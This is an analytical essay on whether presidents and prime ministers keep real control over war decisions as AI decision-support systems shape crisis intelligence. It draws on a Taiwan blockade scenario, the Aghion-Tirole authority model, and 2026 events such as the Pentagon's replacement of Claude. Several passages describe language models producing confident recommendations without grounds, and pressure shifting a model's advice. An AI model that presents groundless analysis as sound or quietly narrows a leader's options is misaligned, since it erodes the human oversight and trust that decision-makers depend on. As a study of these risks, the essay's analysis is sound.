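# Whether National Leaders Keep Real Authority as AI Analysis Becomes Indispensable in Crises

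## How leaders decide in a crisis and where AI now enters

In almost every state, one person or a small group holds the legal right to order military action. In the United States that person is the president, as commander-in-chief; in a parliamentary system it is usually a prime minister acting with the cabinet. These leaders witness almost none of the events they decide about, so they depend on reports that other people gather, sort and interpret. Governments have begun to give parts of that work to artificial intelligence (AI), slowly through the 2010s and much faster since 2024. The leader still gives the order, but it is less clear how much choice remains by the time the decision reaches them.

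Scholars of international relations usually distinguish a crisis from ordinary diplomacy by three features. The stakes are high, often including a real chance of war. Leaders have little time to respond, usually days or hours, and only minutes if a missile launch is reported. Their information is also poor, and may be incomplete, mistaken or planted by the other side. Because high stakes move the decision from specialists to top leaders, and the deadline leaves those leaders too little time to learn the subject, the official with the clearest right to decide has often had the least chance to study the evidence.

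In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) asked a group of technology and regional experts to work through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The experts took the viewpoint of the US National Security Council, the committee of senior officials that advises the president on foreign and military affairs.

### From the source to the leader

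In intelligence work, leaders delegate their "senses and sense-making," as *AI and Expertise* puts it, to a service that can look where they cannot. For example, case officers recruit someone who sits in on another government's deliberations because a policymaker cannot, and satellites photograph enemy missile sites that a military planner cannot walk around. A counterintelligence analyst wrote the article under the pen name Martin for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence.

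In the Taiwan case, intelligence would reach the president in roughly these steps. Satellites, intercepted communications and human sources produce thousands of separate items about ships, ports and orders. Analysts translate and compare them, and discard most. Their agencies turn what remains into written assessments, which may conflict. White House staff officers condense those into a few pages and attach a list of options. A small circle of advisers debates the options, and the president chooses one.

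People have to leave things out at every step, since nobody could read it all. But a leader can also trace a claim back to its source. A president who doubts a claim about the blockade can ask an adviser where it came from. The adviser can ask the agency, and the analyst who wrote the sentence can be made to defend it.

### What the software is

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts and analyses information or proposes options, and leaves the decision to a person. The idea is much older than chatbots. A simple example is a radar display that flags an unidentified aircraft, and a more ambitious one is a statistical model that learns from past attacks to estimate the odds of another. The security consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested tools for anticipating an adversary's attacks, according to *Computer says, “war”?*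 (Erskine and Miller, 2026), the introduction to a collection of research on AI and the decision to go to war. An AI assessment is a judgement or recommendation that a decision-support system wholly or largely produces and that someone passes towards a decision-maker.

Many of the newer systems rest on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Engineers make one by running a huge amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting the numbers whenever a prediction is off. A second round of training, which uses people's ratings and problems with checkable answers, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. At each step in writing an answer, the model computes a probability for every candidate word or part of a word, and the software picks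 one and adds it to the text. The choice usually involves some chance, which is one reason identical questions can bring different answers. The researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler made this point in an analysis cited in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026).

Erskine and Miller argue from this mechanism that language models do not seek the truth and so "always make things up", even when the output happens to match reality. That is a fair description of bare next-word prediction, but it understates the quality of the answers, because the second round of training rewards correct answers and many systems now retrieve documents before they respond. Erskine and Miller are more convincing when they warn that people who mistake fluent text for the product of careful deliberation will defer to it too readily, even though a wrong paragraph reads just as smoothly as a right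 one.

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it work in steps. It can search a database, run a calculation, read the result and continue without a person prompting each step.

### Six points of entry

AI can act at six points on the path from source to leader. The table uses the Taiwan blockade as its example.

| Point on the path | Who does it without AI | What a system could do in the blockade |
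|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Sensor operators, case officers | Pick out naval and coastguard vessels in thousands of satellite images |
| Summarising | Analysts, staff officers | Condense a night's reporting into two pages |
| Estimating intentions | Country specialists | Put a probability on whether Beijing wants talks or surrender |
| Generating options | Military and diplomatic planners | Draft courses of action, from sanctions to naval escorts |
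| Forecasting outcomes | Planners, war-gamers | Simulate China's likely response to each option |
| Recommending | Senior advisers | Rank the options and put one first |

The early rows may matter as much as the last, which attracts the most attention because a machine that recommends war is a vivid image. If the two-page summary omits a report that Chinese ships are letting food cargoes through, the estimate of Beijing's intentions will be harsher and the options will follow from that estimate, even though the president has not rejected any advice or overruled anyone. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, describes AI as "filtering information, sequencing options, and accelerating commitment", and counts this as a way for one side to narrow an opponent's choices. A government that uses AI for these tasks also narrows its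 own leader's choices.

It also matters who owns the AI system, because an assistant from the Department of Defense might recommend different courses of action from one built elsewhere. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded departments to build the most capable tools. In their exercise, once the experts learned that China might have put AI deep in its own chain of command, they could no longer tell whether a given Chinese move came from a person or a program, and so could not say what it meant.

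### Fighting a war and deciding on one

Most public argument about military AI concerns how wars are fought, including the use of drones that choose their own targets and software such as the US military's Maven system, which sifts imagery and suggests targets to human operators. Erskine and Miller want to move attention "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room", where leaders make the earlier decision whether to use force at all. That decision is subject to the United Nations Charter's ban on starting a war, which is separate from the rules on how to fight. A head of government makes it, sometimes with a legislature, whereas an officer approves a target.

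On their account, AI can enter the decision to go to war in two ways. One is automated self-defence, in which a system acts without waiting for a person. For example, software might retaliate against a cyberattack, or two rival underwater drones might react to each other until they are in an armed clash. The other is decision support, in which the system predicts or recommends and humans remain the "final arbiters". Automated self-defence clearly removes human choice, but decision support is harder to judge because a person still chooses and it is unclear how meaningful that choice is.

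Officials tend to answer this doubt by saying that there is a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human *on* the loop, the machine may start acting while a person supervises and can step in. Annett adds a human *near* the loop, who keeps influencing how the system frames problems and where its thresholds lie. The Taiwan president is in the loop, since no escort sails without an order, but this only means that someone approves the action at the end. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that keeping a human there might not stop the AI from "effectively running the show".

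### What is publicly known in late 2026

The record is most complete for the armed forces, especially for their plans. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out its policy in a memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and starts seven projects. Three of them relate to the path described above. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry speeds up AI-based simulation. GenAI.mil gives three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models at every level of classification.

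Hegseth also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what their users intend. He tells officials to track adoption rates and to base future funding on figures for use and mission impact. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The memo is evidence of Hegseth's intent, and its incentives give every command a reason to route more of its analysis through AI. It does not cover how much of that analysis reaches the president, or in what form.

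Evidence of actual operations is patchier. American media reported that the US military used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's leader, and in preparing an operation against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The experts Desmarais interviewed for *AI on the battlefield* could only guess what the model did. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations thought it had handled "more mundane tasks" such as analysing satellite images. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, judged that the military was still in a "trial phase" and said that outsiders can't see software as they can a new kind of ammunition. If Verdi is right, the known uses fall in the first two rows of the table. Errors in those uses can still affect military planning. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false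 intelligence report* that in spring 2026 the US military began planning a response to a false report, written with AI, that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons components.

Intelligence agencies disclose less, but they are clearly moving towards AI. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said in June that the agency could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). The suppliers have been more specific. When Anthropic and the data company Palantir agreed in November 2024 to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies, Palantir promised better intelligence analysis and help for officials "in their decision-making processes". Erskine and Miller conclude that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions on war, through the intelligence that leaders receive. They expect it to have a more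 direct role soon, and call this inevitable.

Public evidence about AI use one step below the president is mostly hypothetical. In the Taiwan exercise, the organisers offered experts an imaginary AI assistant that proposed military options and explained their likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how it worked and why it had made those recommendations, and they wanted to weigh its output against the views of the people around the table. They treated it as one more source of advice, to be trusted only if they had good reason. This is mildly reassuring, but these were specialists in a 2024 workshop, without a real crisis or time pressure.

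Almost nothing is on record about how heads of government use AI, and the little that exists is anecdotal. The best-known case concerns President Donald Trump and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025, and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, according to an official who was present and whose account appears in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026). Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage of TIME's original story that gives Grok's answer, which was that Maduro was deeply unpopular and many would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the operation the next month, crowds celebrated, and officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

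Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked the question, and the available evidence does not establish that a chatbot helped to start a war. There is no public transcript, and no public account of what his human advisers told him about the same question. The answer may have influenced him, confirmed a decision he had already made, or made no difference. Two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump on 28 October to ask whether he had sought advice from Grok for his official duties. In the letter, published by the House Judiciary Democrats (2026), they told him that the law required him to keep the prompts and the outputs. An administration official replied that the White House preserves all the records it must, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Reports Democrats Demand Trump Preserve AI Chats* (2026). Han writes that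 Trump confirmed his own use of AI when reporters asked about it, but declined to say more.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has been more open about using AI, though over a smaller matter. In October 2026 he published an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his view on whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions. An opposition legislator, Na Kyung-won, then consulted Gemini herself, got a response that raised doubts about Lee's position, and accused him of framing his question to get the reply he wanted. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) fears that AI may similarly give leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". A leader in that position could hardly tell whether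 he was deferring to the AI or to himself.

### The signature

A journalist covering the Korean affair asked the computer scientist Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president with an AI assistant remained in control or was merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. Bryson (2026) replied in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use", and that the more powerful the person, the more it matters that a network of others holds that power to account. Her answer shifts the question from the president's thinking to the institutions around the president, but she does not specify what those institutions should look for.

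Suppose the president in the Taiwan case orders naval escorts. Software has condensed the reports, estimated what Beijing wants, drafted five options, forecast the result of each and ranked escorts first. The president may have tested that ranking against other advice and found it sound, or may have approved the top option because nobody in the room had grounds to object. The order is equally lawful and looks the same on paper in both cases. What must be true, beyond the signature, for the president to have made a decision?

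## The right to decide and real control over the decision

Rulers had this problem long before computers. In his early twentieth-century essay "Bureaucracy", reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, the German sociologist Max Weber observed that a political "master" stands before trained officials like a "dilettante facing the expert". He meant this to cover voters, parliaments and elected presidents as well as kings. He thought absolute monarchs were in one sense the weakest of all, because everything they knew came from their officials, whereas a constitutional king could also learn from public criticism. When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

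Weber did not think that being indispensable was enough to give a group power, since slave economies could not run without slaves, yet the slaves had no power. He also described two ways rulers defended themselves against expert officials. A monarch could replace an awkward official with one of the many others hoping for promotion. Rulers also set up councils in which the responsible experts submitted formal papers and other members gave reasoned votes, so that one expert kept another in check. Both defences depend on having other people who know the subject.

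### The Aghion and Tirole model

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a mathematical model on Weber's account. They distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, the effective control over which option the organisation takes, whoever holds that right.

Most of Aghion and Tirole's examples are from business. Shareholders have limited control over the board, the board may defer to the top executives, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions send up. But they also note that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Some gap between the right to decide and real control is therefore normal in any large organisation. It becomes a worry for crisis government when it extends to the few decisions that a leader is supposed to make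 in person.

The model has a "principal" and an "agent", here called the leader and the adviser. They face several courses of action that look alike at first. Doing nothing is worth 0, and at least one course is so bad that someone who can't tell them apart would rather do nothing than pick one at random.

1. The leader studies the case and, with probability E, learns what every option is worth. A higher E takes more effort.
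2. The adviser studies the case too, and learns the same things with probability e.
3. An informed adviser proposes the option that the adviser likes best. An uninformed adviser admits it and recommends doing nothing.
4. An informed leader takes whichever option the leader prefers, regardless of the proposal. An uninformed leader accepts an informed adviser's proposal.

It is sensible for the leader to accept in step 4, because the adviser's favourite option is worth something to the leader on average, even if it isn't the leader's favourite, and the alternatives are a blind guess or inaction. Aghion and Tirole measure this value with a number called congruence, written α. If the leader's best option is worth B, the adviser's favourite is worth αB to the leader on average. If α is 1, the adviser always proposes what a fully informed leader would have picked.

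So the leader decides with probability E and the adviser decides with probability (1 − E)e. In the remaining cases neither knows enough and nothing happens. The leader's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of the leader's effort. The leader could lawfully overrule the adviser in every one of these cases. In the share (1 − E)e that right has no effect on the outcome, because the leader has no grounds for using it.

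### A worked example

Suppose the president in the Taiwan blockade knows the region well and has a competent but overstretched staff, so that E is 0.6 and e is 0.5. The government then adopts an AI system that works out nine cases in ten. The president, who now receives finished analysis on everything, personally works out only one in five, so E falls to 0.2 and e rises to 0.9. This example sets B to 1 and ignores the cost of effort.

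| | Before (E = 0.6, e = 0.5) | After (E = 0.2, e = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader decides | 60% | 20% |
| Adviser decides | 20% | 72% |
| Neither knows, no action | 20% | 8% |
| Leader's payoff if α = 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Leader's payoff if α = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The payoff of 0.78, for instance, is 0.6 from the cases the leader decides plus 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 from those the adviser decides. The adviser's share of decisions more than triples whatever α may be. Whether the president gains from the change depends on α alone, and the break-even point is about 0.77. (It would be a little lower if the table counted the effort that the president saves.)

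A government may therefore handle crises better after it adopts AI even as its leader decides much less than before, and its record of successes would not reveal this. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives one reason why this loss of control matters. He argues that people who exercise power over others must use it for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the authority to hold it. Better results satisfy only the first requirement. If voters chose a president to decide on war, an AI system that makes those decisions well still lacks their authorization.

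In the same model, E would fall because a more capable adviser reduces what the leader gains from studying a case. The leader studies until the benefit of a little more study only just matches the effort, and that benefit is proportional to (1 − αe)B. A leader without personal knowledge can expect αeB from the adviser, while a leader with it gets the full B. When α is 0.9, a rise in e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the gain from personal knowledge from 0.55B to 0.19B. When α is 0.5, the same rise cuts it only from 0.75B to 0.55B. A leader therefore has the least reason to learn a case when the adviser is both capable and well matched to the leader's aims, and real authority can then move to the adviser without anyone seizing it.

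Higher stakes (a larger B), by contrast, make study more worthwhile, so we would expect a president to look harder at a possible war than at a fishing dispute. But crises also make study harder. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with too many matters to oversee, or too little time before a decision is due, approves more proposals without examining them properly.

### When the adviser is a machine

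Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates, and some of their reasoning changes when the adviser is software. In their model, the adviser works harder when the leader interferes less, because a proposal that the leader will probably overrule is hardly worth preparing. They also find that a firm benefits from keeping its managers somewhat overloaded, since busy managers cannot stifle their subordinates' initiative. A language model's answers do not get worse because a leader rejected earlier ones, so leaders can check its work as often as time allows. Giving up control therefore lacks one of the main benefits that Aghion and Tirole describe. This helps leaders who want to keep control, although the people who run and configure the system may still lose motivation if nobody uses their work.

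In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed adviser must admit ignorance, but a language model may write a fluent recommendation anyway. If the president's system always does so, the adviser also decides the 8% of cases in which nobody knows enough, and its share of decisions rises from 72% to 80%. Suppose that acting on a groundless recommendation lowers the president's payoff by c on average. With α at 0.9, the overall payoff falls from 0.85 by 0.08 × c, and the improvement over the old 0.78 disappears once c exceeds roughly 0.85.

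If nine in ten of an AI system's recommendations are sound, a president who cannot tell which ones are groundless should accept them all unless a blunder would lose more than 8.1 times what the best choice would gain. Blunders in ordinary business are seldom that harmful. In a confrontation between nuclear powers one easily could be, and a president who cannot judge a recommendation might then do better to refuse it, despite the system's 90% record.

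In Aghion and Tirole's model, the leader also always knows whether studying the options succeeded. Real readers can be wrong about this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 review of how people supervise AI systems, cites research in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. The review covers ordinary users and software developers, whereas a president has staff who can ask questions, but the staff may have read the same clear summary. A president who feels well informed after reading it and firmly picks the option it made look obvious would consider the decision their own, although in the model it belongs to the adviser.

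The ability to judge a case gives a leader real authority only if the leader uses it, and a leader who has that ability may not. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) formally models a person who can either accept an AI system's answer or work the problem out alone. Working it out takes effort, so the person accepts the system's answer whenever its chance of being right is higher than their own minus an allowance for that effort. If a minister would be right 80% of the time, the system 75%, and the allowance is ten percentage points, the minister rationally accepts the answer that is less likely to be right.

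It is also unclear who the adviser is. A human adviser is one person, whose aims a president can get to know over years, but an AI system's leanings come partly from the company that trained it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls it "stacked delegation" when an organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has already set. To test this, he put 20 business dilemmas to AI models, neutrally and then with added pressure from shareholders, rivals or a looming bankruptcy, 50 times for each version. In one dilemma, contamination in a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company must either halt production or carry on and monitor.

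He counted how often the pressure reversed a model's usual recommendation. An open model from Meta reversed its recommendation in 20 of 30 cases before alignment training, which trains a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After this training, it reversed in 5 of 57 cases. A small OpenAI model reversed in 15 of 60 cases, and a small Anthropic model in 1 of 60.

This is decent evidence that a vendor's training fixes part of α and that customers cannot easily shift it by rewording the question. It is weaker evidence of harm, because the models were small, the prompts were a few sentences long, and a system may be right to keep recommending that a contaminated food line be halted. Park also leaves out organisations that run a system themselves and control its alignment, as a defence ministry might. His more lasting point is that when a system keeps to its recommendation, the customer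 cannot tell whether the reason is strong evidence or prior training.

Lazar asks whether an AI system can itself hold power. If it only carries out rules that people wrote, he thinks the power is theirs. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it operates at a speed and scale that its makers cannot effectively control, the system may be exercising power itself. The answer affects whom a parliament should question afterwards, but not how much control the president has lost.

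### Influence, vetoes, lists and responsibility

Influence is one of several things that are easy to confuse with real authority. Lazar counts changing someone's beliefs as power over them, even by showing them true evidence. By that standard, anyone who briefs the president well exercises power over the president, which is reasonable but too broad for this question. Suppose an ambassador's cable sets out what Chinese officials have said and done, and the president weighs it and changes course. The ambassador influenced a decision that the president made. If the president had changed course only because the ambassador advised it, without forming a view of the reasons, the ambassador would have had real authority.

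Leaders can find it hard to tell whether they control a decision or only have the right to make it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a decision-support system can shape a person's judgement by redirecting their attention and confidence, while that person remains responsible for the final decision.

Presidents can veto any recommendation. In the basic model, a veto is worthless to an uninformed leader, who would be rejecting a proposal with some value and getting nothing in return. But Aghion and Tirole describe an exception in a footnote. If one of the serious options would do the leader real harm and the adviser can prove which one, even an uninformed leader can extract information by refusing to approve anything until the adviser has ruled that option out.

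The method works only with hard information, which the other party can verify at once and at no cost. A dated photograph showing that a port is empty comes close to this. Soft information is a bare suggestion that the listener cannot verify, and a veto cannot turn it into proof. A president therefore gains more from the right to reject an AI recommendation if the system supplies something that people can check.

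Office rules can also weaken a veto without removing it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine an AI system that recommends how to share out work. Under one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. Under another, the recommendations take effect by default and employees must justify any departure. The same software has far more influence under the second arrangement. A president who must explain in writing why the government is departing from the top-ranked option still has a veto, but using it takes more effort.

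Control of the list of options is closer to real authority than either of these. Park applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to argue that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off. Suppose there are ten possible responses to the blockade, and the best is worth 1 to the president. The system shortlists three, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The president studies all three until they are fully clear and chooses the one worth 0.6. That choice is 0.5 better than the worst item on the list, but 0.4 short of the best response, which the system left out. In the model, an informed leader knows the value of every option, so this president does not count as informed, even after studying the whole shortlist. Human advisers have always been able to narrow a leader's options in this way, and Aghion and Tirole allow for it, since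 the adviser in their model passes on only a chosen part of what he has learned.

Responsibility for a decision goes with the office. Yasseri and colleagues place it with the people and organisations that set up, run and oversee a system, and Park warns that people can be accountable without having control, as when managers answer for recommendations whose limits a vendor has set. Lawyers have argued over a similar problem in companies. Under the traditional view that Aghion and Tirole describe, a superior who had the power to intervene should be liable for harm a subordinate caused, at least when the subordinate could not pay for it. A newer view would match liability to real authority, so that a director who oversees a few activities bears more of it than one who oversees hundreds. Voters and historians mostly apply the traditional view to presidents. If the escorts lead to a war, the country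 will hold the president responsible, whether or not the president controlled the choice.

### Three presidents

These distinctions can be tried out on three imaginary presidents who face the same blockade with the same software.

President Adeyemi has followed the system's first choice every time for two years. Each time, Adeyemi reads the main reports behind it, asks the navy what would happen if a Chinese ship opened fire, hears from officials who dislike the plan, and then agrees. Adeyemi has full real authority, and would have rejected a reckless option if the system had put one first on the same evidence. In the model's terms, E is close to 1, and α is so high that the leader and the adviser make the same choice.

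President Brandt has the same record of agreeing with the system. Nobody in Brandt's circle can work out why the system ranks escorts above sanctions, no other agency has produced an estimate, and the answer is due by evening. Brandt accepts the ranking because the system has usually been right, and that may well be the best option available. But Brandt would have ordered sanctions if the system had ranked them first, and so has almost no real authority over the decision despite having full formal authority.

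Brandt chose to trust the system, but this choice differs from the deference that Aghion and Tirole describe, in which a superior stays out of minor matters to encourage subordinates and steps in when something important comes up. They distinguish such deference from rubber-stamping because the superior could have intervened. Brandt cannot intervene with any understanding, and a blockade that may lead to war is the kind of matter for which such a superior would hold power in reserve. Brandt may have exercised real authority earlier, when the government adopted the system, provided that Brandt understood what it was adopting. The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority might still allow deference like Brandt's to be legitimate, but legitimacy is a separate matter from who controls the outcome.

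The system gives President Costa three unranked options: naval escorts, sanctions and an airlift. Costa understands all three, argues about them for a day and picks the airlift, which surprises the staff. But the system has already dropped a fourth option, a private offer to Beijing through another government, because it estimated that talks had a poor chance of success. Costa has real authority to choose among the three options but no control over the exclusion of the fourth. Someone who only counted how often each president departs from expectations would miss this limit and call Costa independent and Adeyemi a captive.

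Costa's control over the decision is a matter of degree. Costa would have less control if the system offered three versions of the same military response than if it offered three different policies, and more if it showed which options it had discarded and the estimates it used to discard them. The most important factor is whether Costa can get a plan for talks without the system. If diplomats can bring a serious plan by morning, the shortlist was a convenience and Costa could have gone beyond it at any time. If only the same system can provide a plan, Costa can choose freely only among the options the system generates.

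## Dependence on AI analysis and the loss of expertise inside governments

Whether diplomats could bring President Costa a plan by morning depends on how much the government can still do without its software. Analysis is *indispensable* when a government cannot get work of similar quality from another source in the time a crisis allows. That source might be a team of analysts, an ally's intelligence service or a second AI system. Because this depends on the time available, an assessment that is replaceable in a long dispute over fishing rights can be indispensable during a missile alert.

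Much AI analysis is useful but not indispensable. If software writes the overnight summary in ten minutes, and two staff officers could write an equally good one by breakfast, then when the software fails, the officers work overnight and the president still gets the summary. Other analysis is customary, meaning people use it because their rules or managers expect it. One US official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) turns staff away if they bring in a product they have not run through AI at least once. That requirement raises the usage figures, but the staff can still do the work by hand, at least for now. A second official, who had access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, could not build agents on it or connect it to an inbox, and used a private Claude subscription at home to do four hours of government work in 20 minutes.

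A withdrawal test can distinguish these cases. If the system were switched off tomorrow, what could the government still assess, how well, and how fast? In the Taiwan blockade, imagery analysts could still count ships, though at fewer ports. Country specialists could still estimate what Beijing wants, perhaps as well as before. But planners might not be able to draft and simulate five courses of action overnight. The answer differs by task, and it should count only people who could start at once, with clearances, access to the raw reports and recent practice.

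Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, said in an interview covered in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Sankar sells the software, so he may be overstating the gain. If his figures are roughly right and the work divides evenly, 50 planners who lost the software with one day to go could prepare only about 70 strikes. A president who wanted the full operation the next morning could not have it, even though nobody had advised against it. This estimate also assumes that the armed forces still employ 50 people who can plan strikes without the software.

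### The Pentagon and Claude

In 2026 the US government nearly ran this test on itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. For much of that time, Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It sat on top of existing software, summarised information, and was not connected to weapons.

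In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the contract. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and made two threats that are hard to reconcile. One was to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut out a supplier whose products it considers open to sabotage. The other was to invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

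Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He wrote, "We don't need it," but in the same post allowed six months to phase it out.

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude inside the secure networks, told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple. The change was still slow because staff had to remove each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Users also had to learn the new model's faults. People who had spent months with Claude knew which of its answers needed a second look, and Kahn expected them to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones.

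In a memo of 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Davies would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists", and only she could grant them. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that each request needed a plan for containing the risk. The order amounts to an official test of whether units can work without the products. Since she allowed for exemptions, Davies evidently thought some units might have nothing to fall back on.

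The Pentagon was slow to replace Claude at first. On 17 March, when US forces were using Claude in operations against Iran, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations off it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Davies issued a second memo on 2 April that restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline from 2 to 29 September, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. On 10 September, 195 days after Trump's order, the under secretary for research, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". On 11 October, Sankar said that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations. The Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's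 Nemotron.

Claude, then, could be replaced over seven months. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Michael had led the failed negotiations and Sankar's company runs Maven, so both had reason to describe the change as easy, but no public evidence contradicts their main point.

The answer is different in a crisis that allows only a few days. If officials need more than a month to begin replacing a tool during a war, that tool is indispensable for any decision due this week, unless the staff can work without it. Officials could probably have moved faster in a real emergency by waiving security reviews, so the seven months are closer to an upper limit on how long replacement takes than to a measurement of it.

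The Pentagon also replaced one AI system with others, which tests its dependence on a supplier much better than its dependence on AI. The change didn't show how well analysts would cope without any language model. The best hint is that the Pentagon kept using Claude in a war for weeks after declaring it a danger to national security. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court. The most likely explanation is that commanders preferred using a supplier their own department had blacklisted to working without one.

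Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". The Pentagon has since turned to more suppliers. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it added Grok and ChatGPT to Gemini on GenAI.mil in August. Having several suppliers protects a government against losing any one of them, but it does not keep analysts in practice.

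The legal fight continues because the government blacklisted Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. That request was still pending in November, and the exclusion remains in force in the meantime. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, predicts that the full court will grant the request.

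### Better software or worse alternatives

A government can come to depend on AI because the system improves or because its own people get worse at analysis. Let A be the quality of the analysis it produces with the system, and H the quality of the best analysis it could produce by the deadline without it. A − H is how much quality the government would lose if it no longer had the system.

Suppose AI analysis (A) scores 80 on some scale and the human alternative (H) scores 75, a gap of 5. The gap grows to 15 if a new model raises A to 90, or if A stays at 80 and H falls to 65. If the government then loses its system, it is as capable as it ever was in the first case, but worse off in the second than before it bought the software. The decline in H also weakens supervision, because the people who could have produced the analysis themselves are usually best able to tell when the software is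 wrong.

The argument that automation erodes expertise goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may perform like an inexperienced one. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, when the job needs the most skill.

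Bainbridge noticed that the problem would get worse with time. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never have acquired. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice. She also argued that if a computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

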